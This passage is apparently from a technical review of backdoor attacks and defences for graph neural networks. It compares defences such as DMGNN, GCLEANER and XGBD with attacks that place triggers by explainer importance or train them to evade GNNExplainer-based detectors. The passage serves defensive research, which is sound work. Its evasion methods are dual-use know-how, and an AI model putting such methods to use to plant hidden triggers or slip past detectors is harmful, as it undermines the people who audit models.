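D4Explainer can also add edges, which is useful for understanding a model. For example, it could turn a tree into a cycle by adding the missing edge. This is a problem for removing triggers, because D4Explainer might change the label by adding evidence for another class and leave the trigger untouched. Sui and colleagues do not say whether they restrict it to deletions.

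Chen and colleagues designed reverse sampling to generate a typical pattern for a whole class, independent of any particular input. DMGNN uses it to choose which nodes and edges to delete around one node, but the paper does not explain how the method matches a graph grown from random noise to actual nodes and edges.

The noise affects only edges, and Chen and colleagues left node features to future work. DMGNN can delete a trigger node with unusual features by cutting its edges, but it has no obvious way to undo a trigger written into the features of an existing node.

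### Results against three attacks

DMGNN requires the suspect dataset and a model trained on it, with access to the model's gradients, but the defender doesn't need clean data or have to know the target label.

Sui and colleagues tested DMGNN on three citation networks (Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv) and on Flickr, a social network. They poisoned 3% of the training nodes and averaged the results over five runs. The attacks were DPGBA, the Graph Trojaning Attack and UGBA, which makes trigger nodes similar to the nodes they are attached to. Without a defence, the ASR was between 0.855 and 0.956. DMGNN cut it to between 0.005 and 0.025.

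The table gives the results for DPGBA. RIGBD is a defence that drops edges at random and looks for predictions that change.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, RIGBD | ASR, DMGNN | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, RIGBD | Clean accuracy, DMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.956 | 0.123 | 0.014 | 0.827 | 0.799 | 0.811 |
| Pubmed | 0.899 | 0.118 | 0.021 | 0.853 | 0.785 | 0.819 |
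| Flickr | 0.922 | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.456 | 0.408 | 0.438 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.949 | 0.114 | 0.013 | 0.677 | 0.603 | 0.649 |

The other two baselines, which cut edges between dissimilar nodes, left DPGBA's ASR above 0.85 on every dataset and were almost as weak against UGBA. Sui and colleagues did not test the autoencoder, so their results do not show whether DMGNN beats a real outlier test against the older attacks.

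Part of DMGNN's lead over RIGBD may come from the experimental set-up. Sui and colleagues poisoned different numbers of nodes in different classes, and they argue that RIGBD loses accuracy when many poisoned nodes belong to one class. On Cora, DMGNN kept the ASR below 0.03 when they varied the share of poisoned nodes from 1% to 9%.

In ablations, also run against DPGBA, removing the counterfactual loss raised the ASR on OGB-arxiv from 0.013 to 0.718. Without reverse sampling, the ASR still fell sharply, but clean accuracy on Pubmed was more than 20% lower than with the full method. These results suggest that the counterfactual loss finds the trigger, while reverse sampling keeps the method from deleting too much of the real graph.

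Lowering $\lambda$ below 0.1 or the confidence threshold below 0.9 raised the ASR. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 lowered accuracy on Cora by 2% and required a lot of computation. Sui and colleagues could choose these values by measuring the ASR, but a defender who does not have the trigger cannot measure it.

It is also unclear which model produced these numbers. Deleting triggers from the training data removes the backdoor only if the defender then trains a new model, and the paper does not describe retraining or any other change to the weights. If Sui and colleagues instead deleted triggers from the test nodes and ran the old model, the low ASR shows that DMGNN can clean an input, much like Jiang and Li's edge deletion, but the backdoor would remain in the model.

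Retraining would also expose the new model to a small number of mislabelled nodes, because a poisoned node keeps its false label after the trigger is removed. Sui and colleagues criticise RIGBD for not restoring the original labels, but they do not describe a step in DMGNN that restores them.

### No independent retest

No one appears to have retested DMGNN independently. *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, published in August 2025, lists it as a baseline, but all twelve of its DMGNN results, for both ASR and accuracy, are identical to those of Sui and colleagues. They were almost certainly copied, because the two papers used different set-ups. The 2025 paper poisoned only 10 nodes on Cora, where 3% of the training set would be about 65, and averaged over three GNN designs that did not include the one Sui and colleagues had used.

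Mixing the two set-ups produces odd comparisons. On OGB-arxiv under the Graph Trojaning Attack, the 2025 table gives a clean accuracy of 64.4% without a defence and 67.1% with DMGNN, so DMGNN appears to raise accuracy. In the original experiment, DMGNN slightly lowered accuracy, from 67.6% to 67.1%.

Three later papers, *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026), compare their defences with edge pruning, outlier detection and RIGBD, but not with DMGNN.

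No one has published an attack designed to evade DMGNN. DPGBA is a hard test for outlier detectors, but its generator was not trained against a counterfactual explainer. The 2025 paper argues that DMGNN cannot handle clean-label attacks, but leaves the corresponding cells of its table empty. The argument is plausible for training data, because removing the trigger from a correctly labelled node may not change its predicted label.

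### Repairing the weights directly

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) repair the model itself in *No Matter What You Do*. Their method, GCLEANER, also dates from October 2024 and shares several authors with DMGNN. It works on graph classifiers and needs some clean graphs but not the training data, so it suits a defender who has downloaded a finished model. The main experiments used 3% of the clean data, taken from the test set.

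GCLEANER first builds a substitute for the trigger. It runs GNNExplainer on clean graphs, finds the least important nodes and replaces them with a small generated subgraph. It then trains the generator until the model gives very similar outputs for different graphs containing this subgraph. The idea is that a real trigger overrides everything else in a graph. On backdoored models, the similarity between inputs was 0.79 to 0.91 with the trigger and 0.42 to 0.50 without it.

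Next, GCLEANER makes the model unlearn the substitute trigger. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean graphs and freezes it as a teacher. It then trains the original model to give the same output for a graph with and without the substitute trigger, while staying close to the teacher on clean graphs. To limit damage to normal features, another loss compares heat maps of node importance after each layer.

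On four datasets and four attacks, this cut the ASR from 77–100% to below 7%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also checked each class separately. They found that the target class lost some accuracy and that the heat maps reduced this loss.

On the AIDS dataset, the ASR after unlearning was 15% to 31% when GCLEANER put the substitute at random positions, and 2% to 7% when it used positions selected with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer or SubgraphX. Selecting these positions is easier than finding a trigger, because the explainer only has to identify nodes that do not matter in a clean graph. This may be why all three explainers worked about equally well.

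Before unlearning, the substitutes placed at random positions activated the target label in 82% to 100% of cases, about as often as those placed with an explainer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that random placement can find a natural weakness of the model instead of the attacker's trigger. A defender who saw a substitute work 100% of the time might think the search had succeeded, remove that weakness and leave much of the backdoor in place.

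### When the repair removes the wrong thing

Once a repair removes the backdoor, the defender no longer has to run an explainer on every new input. But if the defender deletes the wrong edges from a training set and retrains, the error can affect every later prediction, whereas a wrong deletion by Jiang and Li's detector may spoil only one.

Even a method with a low error rate could alter more nodes than the attacker did. Cora has about 2,166 training nodes in this set-up, and a method that wrongly edited 5% of the clean ones would alter 105. Sui and colleagues do not report how many clean nodes DMGNN edits, but the Pubmed ablation shows how much harm careless deletion can do.

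The target class is most at risk, because DMGNN looks for patterns that strongly support the target label, and genuine members of the class have them too. Overall accuracy can hide the damage. On OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes, a model that could no longer recognise one average class would lose only about 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. DMGNN lost 2.8 points there under DPGBA, and the paper does not break the loss down by class.

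## Attacks that use an explainer to choose where the trigger goes

Three years before GCLEANER, attackers were using explainers to find unimportant nodes for their triggers. They reasoned that a defender will look first at the parts of a graph that matter most to the prediction, so a trigger should be safer elsewhere.

This reasoning combines the claim that choosing the trigger's position with an explainer raises the ASR with the claim that it makes the trigger harder to detect. The two papers that studied placement measured only the ASR and the loss of clean accuracy. The evidence on detection comes from later work on detectors, and it gives little support to the second claim.

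### Placement by GNNExplainer and GraphLIME

Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) introduced the first attack of this kind in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*. For graph classification, they trained an ordinary model and used GNNExplainer to rank the nodes of each graph by importance. They then compared placing the same kind of trigger on random nodes, the most important nodes and the least important nodes. The trigger replaced the edges among the selected nodes without adding any nodes to the graph.

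The experiments used Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules, and 995 graphs of activity in a Facebook community. For the Facebook graphs, the model has to recognise whether the node labels record something spreading through the network. The attack poisoned 5% of the training graphs. The trigger had a density of 0.8 and was 20% of the size of the average graph, or about six atoms in a molecule and 19 people in a Facebook graph.

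For node classification, the attack puts the trigger in the node features instead. In Cora and CiteSeer, another citation network, each paper has a list of words, marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. The trigger sets 10% of these entries to 1. The attack ranks the words with GraphLIME, an explainer that fits a simpler model to the area around one node and returns the features that best account for the prediction. It poisons 15% of the training nodes.

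The table gives the ASR in percent, with the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

| Dataset | Model | Random | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | GIN | 98.2 (2.8) | 93.7 (1.7) | 97.7 (2.7) |
| Mutagenicity | GraphSAGE | 79.7 (1.0) | 73.6 (0.6) | 82.2 (0.7) |
| Facebook | GIN | 100 (3.9) | 95.4 (3.3) | 100 (0.5) |
| Facebook | GraphSAGE | 64.2 (2.3) | 67.2 (2.6) | 69.6 (2.9) |
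| Cora | GAT | 86.0 (2.2) | 84.1 (0.7) | 84.2 (2.0) |
| CiteSeer | GAT | 96.4 (1.7) | 95.3 (1.4) | 96.3 (1.7) |

Low-importance placement had a higher ASR than high-importance placement in all six tests, although the gap on Cora was only 0.1 points. Its ASR was higher than that of random placement in two tests, equal in one and lower in three, so an attacker who already places triggers at random would gain little from the explainer.

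Both gains over random placement occurred with GraphSAGE, and both may be due to chance. The larger gain, 5.3 points on Facebook, is a difference of about nine graphs out of roughly 166 triggered test graphs, and Xu, Xue and Picek do not report how much the results varied across repeated runs.

The effect on clean accuracy was also inconsistent. Low-importance placement reduced the drop from 3.9 points to 0.5 with GIN on Facebook, but increased it from 2.3 to 2.9 with GraphSAGE on the same data.

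Cost, at least, is no obstacle. On a laptop processor, choosing a position took 0.65 seconds per molecule and 0.06 seconds per Cora paper.

The feature trigger is conspicuous wherever it is placed. On Cora, 10% of the features is 143 of 1,433 words, and counting the words listed for each paper might reveal a change that large. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* criticises the GraphLIME attack for setting no reasonable limits on the altered features and for ignoring how a GNN passes information between nodes.

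### A closer comparison of the two extremes

Xu, Xue and Picek suggested that high-importance placement does worse because replacing the most important subgraph blurs the difference between the classes, which leaves the model less capacity to learn the trigger. They did not test this explanation, and Xu, Abad and Picek (2023) remark in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* that the earlier paper had offered only assumptions about its results.

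The 2023 study covers only node classification with feature triggers, again on Cora and CiteSeer. The researchers used GNNExplainer in place of GraphLIME, poisoned 10% of the training nodes and halved the trigger to 5% of the features. That is about 72 words on Cora and 185 on CiteSeer. They ran each test ten times. The table gives the ASR in percent, with the drop in clean accuracy in brackets.

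| Dataset | Model | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 90.1 (0.3) | 98.7 (0.3) |
| Cora | GAT | 97.9 (0.3) | 99.9 (0.3) |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 97.7 (0.3) | 99.0 (0.2) |
| CiteSeer | GAT | 98.5 (0.7) | 99.9 (0.8) |

Placing the trigger in the least important features always gave a higher ASR than placing it in the most important ones, by 8.6 points with GCN on Cora and by one or two points elsewhere. The standard deviations of the ASR were all below 0.3 points, so these gaps are unlikely to be noise. Clean accuracy barely changed. Xu, Abad and Picek did not test random placement, so although their results confirm that the least important features are the better choice of the two, they don't show that an attacker needs an explainer.

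### Why the least important features did better

To explain the gap, Xu, Abad and Picek ran GNNExplainer a second time, on the backdoored model and the triggered test nodes. They wanted to know whether the features that now mattered most were the ones that carried the trigger. If $T$ is the set of $n$ features the attacker changed and $P$ is the set of $n$ features that GNNExplainer ranks highest in the backdoored model, their measure is

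$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{n}$$

A recall of 1 means the explainer's top features are exactly the trigger. Picking at random would give a recall of about 0.05, because the trigger covers 5% of the features.

Most triggered nodes had a recall above 0.5, whichever position the attacker used. Recall was generally much higher for nodes on which the attack succeeded than for those on which it failed. In three of the four combinations of dataset and model, fewer nodes had a low recall when the attacker placed the trigger on unimportant features. Xu, Abad and Picek conclude that the backdoored model recognises the trigger more reliably on such features.

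The exception was GCN on Cora, where high-importance placement also gave high recall on the nodes where the attack failed. The researchers suspected that recall was high on these nodes because the most important features already supported the node's original label, so the explainer could rank them highly even if the model was ignoring the trigger.

They checked this by doubling both sets to $2n$ features. On Cora, $T$ then contains the 72 trigger features and the next 72 in the clean model's ranking. If the backdoored model relies on the trigger alone, the extra features should be irrelevant and recall should fall to about 72/144, or 0.5. Recall fell by about half on nodes where the attack had succeeded. It stayed high on nodes where the attack had failed under high-importance placement, and the model had given each of these nodes its original label.

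This supports their account. However, the explainer in the published algorithm looks for features that support the target label, even on nodes where the model predicted a different label, so it does not directly show why the model kept the original label.

An attack on the most important features may also be weaker for a simpler reason. If the trigger sets features to 1, as in the 2021 attack, it changes nothing where the paper already contains an important word. If the word is absent, the trigger adds it, and that word may be typical of the original class.

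A later attack on graph classifiers follows the same logic. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a type of node that already occurs in the data as its trigger. It recommends the type that is least important in graphs outside the target class, because an important type might lead the model to associate the trigger with the wrong labels. The method measures importance by a node's share of possible connections, without an explainer. By contrast, *Graph Neural Backdoor* describes an attack that places motif triggers at the positions with the highest importance scores.

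### The claim about detection

Xu, Xue and Picek argued that a randomly placed trigger will probably land on a part of the graph that is important to the prediction, where a defender can easily detect it. They therefore recommended placing the trigger on the least important nodes. They did not run a detector, though, and listed defences as future work. Xu, Abad and Picek did not run a detector either.

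The small drop in clean accuracy does not fill this gap, because a detector examines the graphs that carry the trigger.

### Detection of low-importance triggers

Downer and colleagues ran the missing test on graph classifiers, with 159 attacks that placed the trigger in a low-importance position and 544 that placed it at random. All the attacks used random triggers. At its best setting for each placement, the seven-metric detector had an average F1 of 0.797 for low-importance placement and 0.809 for random placement.

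Even this small difference depends on how many positive measurements are required. Low-importance triggers were slightly easier to detect when two were required (0.797 against 0.786) and slightly harder when three were required (0.787 against 0.809).

XGBD flags a graph when its explanation alone has a very low loss. Its F1 was clearly higher on low-importance triggers, at 0.741 against 0.608. The F1 of ES rose slightly, from 0.537 to 0.569. The table gives F1 by dataset, with two positive measurements required for the seven-metric detector.

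| Dataset | Seven-metric, random | Seven-metric, low-importance | XGBD, random | XGBD, low-importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.733 |
| AIDS | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.811 |
| PROTEINS | 0.852 | 0.796 | 0.631 | 0.706 |
| DBLP | 0.756 | 0.784 | 0.347 | 0.661 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.704 | 0.654 | 0.566 | 0.604 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 0.858 | 0.894 | 0.705 | 0.867 |

XGBD scored higher on low-importance triggers in five of the six datasets. DBLP accounts for about half of the total improvement, so the average overstates the improvement on the other datasets. On IMDB-MULTI, XGBD and ES have exactly the same F1 of 0.867, which may be a copying error.

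A difference in the share of poisoned graphs cannot explain the improvement. By the same rough estimate as before, flagging every graph would score about 0.67 on the low-importance tests and 0.64 on the random ones, so XGBD did better than flagging everything on low-importance triggers and worse on random triggers.

However, the attacks with low-importance placement were stronger. Their ASR was 0.80 with 10% of the training graphs poisoned and 0.82 with 20%, compared with 0.63 and 0.66 for random placement. This advantage is much larger than the one Xu, Xue and Picek found, and some of it may come from differences between the two sets of attacks in trigger size, dataset or model.

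Downer and colleagues found that stronger attacks tend to be easier to detect. Low-importance placement could have made triggers somewhat harder to find, and their greater strength could have cancelled out that effect. An attacker could also shrink the trigger until the ASR falls back to 0.65, which might make it harder to detect. Comparing the two placements at the same ASR would show whether placement itself affects detection, but Downer and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

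They attribute their result to the trigger's shape. A random trigger has an artificial pattern of edges, which still looks artificial when the trigger is moved to unimportant nodes. This could account for the seven-metric detector's results, since some of its metrics depend on the number of neighbours each node has. It fits XGBD less well, because XGBD does not measure shape.

Downer and colleagues also examined cases where exactly two of the seven measurements were positive. For low-importance triggers, Elbow, the point at which the explainer's loss levels off, accounted for the largest share of these positives, at 17.6%. They interpret this as a sign that the trigger still affects the explainer's loss curve. But equal shares would be 14.3% each, so Elbow's was only slightly higher than that, and it was larger for random triggers, at 20.7%.

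### Detection of high-importance triggers

Guan and colleagues also followed the 2021 attack, but put the trigger on the nodes that GNNExplainer had ranked highest in a clean model. If importance in the clean model determined how easily a detector finds a trigger, these triggers should be the easiest to find. The table gives XGBD's AUC for random placement, then for high-importance placement.

| Dataset | SubgraphX | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
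|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.80 | 0.93, 0.81 |
| AIDS | 0.78, 0.84 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.86, 0.84 |
| ENZYMES | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.81, 0.81 |

With SubgraphX, the default explainer, the AUC was lower for high-importance triggers than for random triggers on MUTAG and ENZYMES. It was higher on AIDS, even using the lower of the two values that Guan and colleagues report for high-importance triggers there. With the other two explainers, the AUC for high-importance triggers was lower or the same on every dataset. Most of these differences are no larger than the spread between runs, which was 0.13 for random triggers on AIDS with SubgraphX.

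There is no sign that placing a trigger in a high-importance position makes it easier for XGBD to detect, and there is a hint that it makes detection harder. The low-loss baseline, which uses no explainer, detected these triggers about as well as randomly placed ones. Its AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.87 on MUTAG and from 0.83 to 0.84 on the other two datasets.

XGBD may find triggers more easily when the model has learned them strongly, wherever they are placed, which could explain both sets of results. In the 2021 tests on graphs, high-importance placement had a lower ASR than random placement in three cases out of four. In the tests by Downer and colleagues, low-importance placement had a higher ASR. This explanation is a guess, because no one has tested all three placements against one detector with the same triggers and datasets.

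### Importance before and after poisoning

The attacker and the detector use explainers on different models. The attacker ranks the nodes of a clean graph using a model trained without the trigger. The detector examines the altered graph using a model trained on poisoned data. Nodes that did not affect the clean model's prediction can have the largest effect on the backdoored model's prediction.

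In an invented example, a clean model gives a molecule a probability of 0.90 for "mutagenic". The probability is still 0.89 after we delete three carbon atoms at one end. The explainer ranks these atoms last, so the attacker puts the trigger there. The backdoored model gives the triggered molecule a probability of 0.98 for "not mutagenic". This probability drops to 0.10 when we delete the same three atoms, so a detector that runs the explainer on this model should rank these atoms first.

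Under low-importance placement, the trigger features came from the bottom 5% of the clean model's ranking. In the backdoored model, the 2023 recall scores were above 0.5 for most nodes, so more than half of the trigger features had moved into the top 5% for those nodes. The scores for high-importance placement are less informative, because features that were already important before poisoning may still rank high for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

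However, this check does not separate the effect of poisoning the model from the effect of changing the input. If the trigger adds a word that was absent from a paper, the word may become more important simply because it is now there. Running the explainer on triggered nodes with the clean model would separate the two effects, but Xu, Abad and Picek do not report this test. The difference between successful and failed attacks still suggests that the model's reliance on the trigger contributes.

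Xu, Abad and Picek's evidence also comes from triggers in node features, while the detector results come from subgraph triggers. They left graph classification to future work. The closest evidence for graph classification comes from Guan and colleagues, who plotted a few MUTAG molecules in which SubgraphX's explanations matched triggers of three and four nodes very well. They attribute this to the backdoored model relying almost completely on the trigger. These few examples cannot show how often such matches occur, and Downer and colleagues found much less consistent explanations with other explainers.

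### Triggers that stay unimportant

Recent work on clean-label attacks suggests that it is difficult to make a trigger that controls the backdoored model's prediction but ranks low in importance. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, measured how many of the most important nodes around a poisoned training node belong to the trigger. They adapted three existing attacks on node classifiers to leave the labels unchanged and added a fourth that uses random subgraphs.

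| Attack | Share of the three most important nodes in the trigger, Cora | ASR, Pubmed |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraphs | 12.3% | 22.2% |
| Graph Trojaning Attack, adapted | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| DPGBA, adapted | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| UGBA, adapted | 42.4% | 71.1% |

The order is the same in both columns, although the two measurements come from different datasets. Increasing the number of poisoned nodes from 100 to 300 raised the ASR by less than one point for every attack. Zhang, Ma and Dai explain that, because the labels are correct, the model can learn them from the nodes' ordinary neighbours and ignore the trigger.

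They also offer a theorem. For a node $i$ with $deg_i$ edges, it limits the probability that the model predicts the target label $y_t$ to

$$P\big(f(v_i) = y_t\big) \le 2d \exp\left(-\frac{deg_i\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\lVert \mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the trigger's share of the most important nodes, $d$ is the number of features, $S$ is the largest possible feature value, and $\mu_{y_t}$ and $\mu_{y_i}$ are the average features of the target class and the node's own class. The limit rises with $\gamma$, which seems to prove that an unimportant trigger must fail.

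On a dataset like Cora, however, the limit is too high to rule anything out. Cora has $d = 1433$ features with values between 0 and $S$, so the squared distance between two class averages cannot exceed $dS^2$. For a node with four edges, the limit is then at least $2 \times 1433 \times e^{-2}$, or about 388. Since a probability can never exceed 1 anyway, the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

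These results do not show that an effective trigger must dominate every explanation. The adapted UGBA attack succeeded 71% of the time on Pubmed, yet on Cora fewer than half of the top three nodes belonged to its trigger. That share may be low partly because Zhang, Ma and Dai examined poisoned training nodes, whose ordinary neighbours also support the target label. A test node from another class lacks that support, so the trigger should matter more there. A defender would therefore find it harder to detect triggers in training data than in such test nodes.

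Zhang, Ma and Dai respond by training triggers to rank among the most important nodes, the reverse of what Xu, Xue and Picek recommended. This gives the trigger the property that explanation-based detectors search for.

Hiding a trigger in the features may help an attacker more than moving it to an unimportant position. SPEAR, a recent attack on node classifiers, changes only node features. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that SPEAR kept an ASR above 60% against RIGBD on every dataset, and above 89% on most, while RIGBD held the subgraph attacks below 15%. RIGBD failed because dropping edges around a SPEAR-poisoned node changed the prediction no more than it did around a clean node. Downer et al. and Guan et al. tested graph classifiers, so their results do not show whether ES, XGBD or the seven-metric detector would find a trigger like SPEAR's.

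An attacker who wants low importance scores to protect a subgraph trigger from detection would have to measure those scores on a model that has already learned the trigger. Later attacks do this by optimising the trigger against the explainer.

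## Attacks that aim at the explainer itself

To test their detector, Downer and colleagues trained triggers to get low importance from GNNExplainer on a backdoored model. Other researchers have studied attacks on GNN explainers in more depth, but on models without a backdoor.

### Triggers trained against GNNExplainer

The adaptive attack uses a generator, a small neural network that learns which edges to add to a graph. The attacker runs an imitation of GNNExplainer on a substitute model and trains the generator to choose edges that get low mask weights. The attacker also retrains the substitute model on the poisoned graphs, so the imitation explains a backdoored model.

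Downer and colleagues ran 93 of these attacks. At its best setting, the seven-metric detector averaged an F1 of 0.723 against them, compared with 0.809 against random triggers. No other attack in the study brought the best average this low. By the same rough estimate as before, flagging every graph would score about 0.62 on the adaptive triggers and 0.64 on the random ones, so the detector's advantage over doing that fell from about 0.17 to 0.10.

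The table gives F1 by dataset, with two positive measurements required for the seven-metric detector.

| Dataset | Seven-metric, random | Seven-metric, adaptive | XGBD, random | XGBD, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.732 | 0.689 | 0.789 | 0.481 |
| AIDS | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.708 | 0.348 |
| PROTEINS | 0.852 | 0.744 | 0.631 | 0.195 |
| DBLP | 0.756 | 0.657 | 0.347 | 0.689 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.704 | 0.618 | 0.566 | 0.247 |
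| IMDB-MULTI | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.705 | 0.535 |

XGBD's F1 fell far more than the seven-metric detector's on five of the six datasets, but almost doubled on DBLP. ES had a slightly higher average F1 on adaptive triggers than on random ones. The generator therefore hid its triggers better from some explanation-based methods than from others.

Hiding the trigger had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR was 0.67 with 10% of the training graphs poisoned, compared with 0.63 for random triggers, and 0.61 with 20% poisoned, compared with 0.66.

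### What the adaptive attack leaves alone

Downer and colleagues assume an attacker who knows their whole detector, but the attacker's trigger generator uses very little of that knowledge. It is trained only to lower the total mask weight of the edges it adds. Its training does not penalize changes to node degree variance, which can be computed without the explainer, or to the shape of the explainer's loss curve.

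The results suggest that these omissions mattered. Among graphs with exactly two positive measurements, the two loss-curve measurements, Elbow and Curvature, accounted for 44% of the positives for adaptive triggers and 39% for random ones. They would account for 29% if every measurement contributed equally. Downer and colleagues argue that a trigger still has to be strong enough to work, and that this strength is visible in the loss curve.

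The imitation is also simpler than the detector's GNNExplainer. It minimises only the prediction loss, while GNNExplainer also heavily penalises mask weights that are not close to 0 or 1. Edges that score low in the imitation may therefore score higher in the real explainer.

The defenders built this attack themselves, using a small generator trained for 20 epochs on a laptop. An outside attacker would have more reason to keep improving it, and could train against several of the measurements at once. The detector would therefore probably score lower than the F1 of 0.723 against a determined attacker.

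A defender might switch to an explainer that the attacker did not expect. That would weaken the detector even against random triggers, because other explainers do not support all seven measurements. With the best required number for each dataset, the mean F1 on random triggers was 0.83 with GNNExplainer, 0.71 with PGExplainer and 0.70 with Captum. Downer and colleagues do not report how well the adaptive attack works against PGExplainer or Captum.

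### Changing a prediction and hiding the edges responsible

*Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (Fan, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes GEAttack, which trained against an imitation of GNNExplainer before the adaptive attack did. GEAttack adds edges to one node of a citation network to change the node's predicted label. The model is clean and the attack happens after the model has been trained, so there is no backdoor. The attacker knows the model completely and can add as many edges as the node already has.

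Fan and colleagues first showed that GNNExplainer can help an inspector find edges added by an attacker. When an established attack called Nettack added edges, the explainer tended to rank them near the top, especially around nodes with few neighbours. GEAttack is designed to change the label while keeping the added edges low in that ranking.

The table compares it with Nettack and randomly added edges. The first number is NDCG, a ranking score in percent that is higher when the added edges are nearer the top of the explainer's list. The number in brackets is the ASR, here the share of attacked nodes whose label changed.

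| Dataset | Random edges | Nettack | GEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 39.2 (56%) | 38.5 (99%) | 36.1 (100%) |
| Cora | 34.2 (63%) | 36.5 (100%) | 35.6 (100%) |
| ACM | 36.7 (64%) | 46.9 (98%) | 24.4 (100%) |

GEAttack's edges changed the label every time, yet GNNExplainer ranked them about as low as random edges on Cora and lower on the other two datasets. This is the clearest evidence that GNNExplainer can miss edges that decide a prediction. GEAttack's advantage over Nettack is large on ACM but only about one or two points on the others, probably less than the spread between runs.

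GNNExplainer's explanations still contained 65% of GEAttack's edges on Cora, 64% on CiteSeer and 38% on ACM. An inspector who read the whole explanation would have seen many of them, mixed in with a larger number of ordinary edges.

A simpler attack avoided only the edges that GNNExplainer had already selected. On Cora this restriction made almost no difference: the NDCG was 43.5 with it and 43.4 without it. Low-importance placement similarly had only a weak effect on detection. In both cases the attacker consults an explanation once and does not account for how the attack will change it.

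Fan and colleagues write that the aims of changing a prediction and evading the explainer "essentially contradict each other". They found a trade-off on Cora when they gave more weight to hiding the edges. The attack success rate stayed at 100% up to a weight of 20 and fell to 95% at 50. Raising the weight above 50 did not lower the explainer's detection rate any further.

### Changing the explanation and keeping the prediction

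A second group of attacks changes the explanation without changing the predicted label. The studies of these attacks also used clean models and altered the graphs after training.

*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* limits the attacker to changing two edges. The attacker may not delete edges in the original explanation, and the altered graph must keep its predicted label and a similar distribution of node degrees. The attacker sees the original explanation and knows the loss that the explainer minimises, but not the explainer's other settings.

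The table shows the share of edges in the original explanation that are missing from the new one. OGBN-Products is a large network of products, and the GSAT method trains its explainer together with the classifier.

| Dataset | Explainer | Two random changes | Two optimised changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GNNExplainer | 35% | 65% |
| MUTAG | PGExplainer | 45% | 65% |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 26% | 70% |
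| OGBN-Products | GNNExplainer | 21% | 42% |
| OGBN-Products | PGExplainer | 8% | 36% |
| OGBN-Products | GSAT | 12% | 32% |

Random changes matter as much as optimised ones for judging explainers. On MUTAG, two random changes replaced about a third of GNNExplainer's explanation, so an attacker accounts for only part of the 65%. Some of the rest may need no change to the graph, because GNNExplainer, which the seven-metric detector depends on, can give significantly different explanations from one run to the next. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* and excluded GNNExplainer from their main experiments for that reason.

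Retraining the model adds another source of variation. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a GNN's own robustness can vary substantially with its random starting weights, so it averages its results over ten separately trained models.

Switching explainers gives only partial protection. The attack on MUTAG graphs also replaced 54% of the explanation from a gradient-based method it had not targeted, while random changes replaced 18%. For three other kinds of explainer, the attack replaced between 35% and 40%. An attacker who did not know the explainer's loss function and guessed a simple one still replaced 43% to 49% of the explanations from the three targeted methods on MUTAG.

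In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the explainer. Their attack, GXAttack, targets node classifiers explained by PGExplainer, the most stable explainer in an earlier comparison. They report that the altered graphs also misled GNNExplainer and SubgraphX, the default explainer in XGBD.

An explanation can change and still be correct. If adding two edges leads the model to use different evidence for the same label, a good explainer should report the difference. Li, Geisler and colleagues require changes to be small and to preserve the prediction, and they hypothesise that such changes very likely preserve the model's reasoning too. Measuring the overlap between two explanations cannot test that hypothesis. Datasets with known correct explanations give firmer evidence.

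A misled explainer can cause a backdoor detector to miss a triggered graph. Suppose the model gives a triggered graph a probability of 0.98 for the target label, but the explainer returns a few harmless edges. The probability is 0.12 for those edges alone and 0.97 for the rest of the graph, which still contains the trigger. ES is then -0.85, and the graph easily passes Jiang and Li's test. XGBD would also find a high loss on the harmless edges and treat the graph as clean.

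No one appears to have tested whether two extra edges can shift an explanation away from a working trigger. This may be harder than changing the explanation of a clean prediction, since a trigger usually influences the prediction more than any single part of a clean graph does.

### What a certificate covers

Some researchers have tried to make explainers more robust. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) bases its explanations on decision boundaries that many graphs of a class share, so that noise in one graph affects the explanation less. V-InfoR is designed to explain graphs that contain noisy or adversarial edges. Li, Pang and colleagues found both methods ineffective against the stronger attacks from the 2024 fragility paper.

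They therefore built XGNNCert, which they present as the first GNN explainer with a mathematical guarantee. It works on graph classification as follows:

1. A fixed hash function assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups, 70 by default. The assignment does not depend on which edges the graph contains.
2. For each group, XGNNCert builds a new graph from the real edges in that group and every possible edge in about 30% of the other groups.
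3. The classifier labels each of these graphs, and the label with the most votes wins.
4. The explainer scores the edges of each graph that received the winning label. An edge gets a vote when its score is among the highest in that graph, and the $k$ real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

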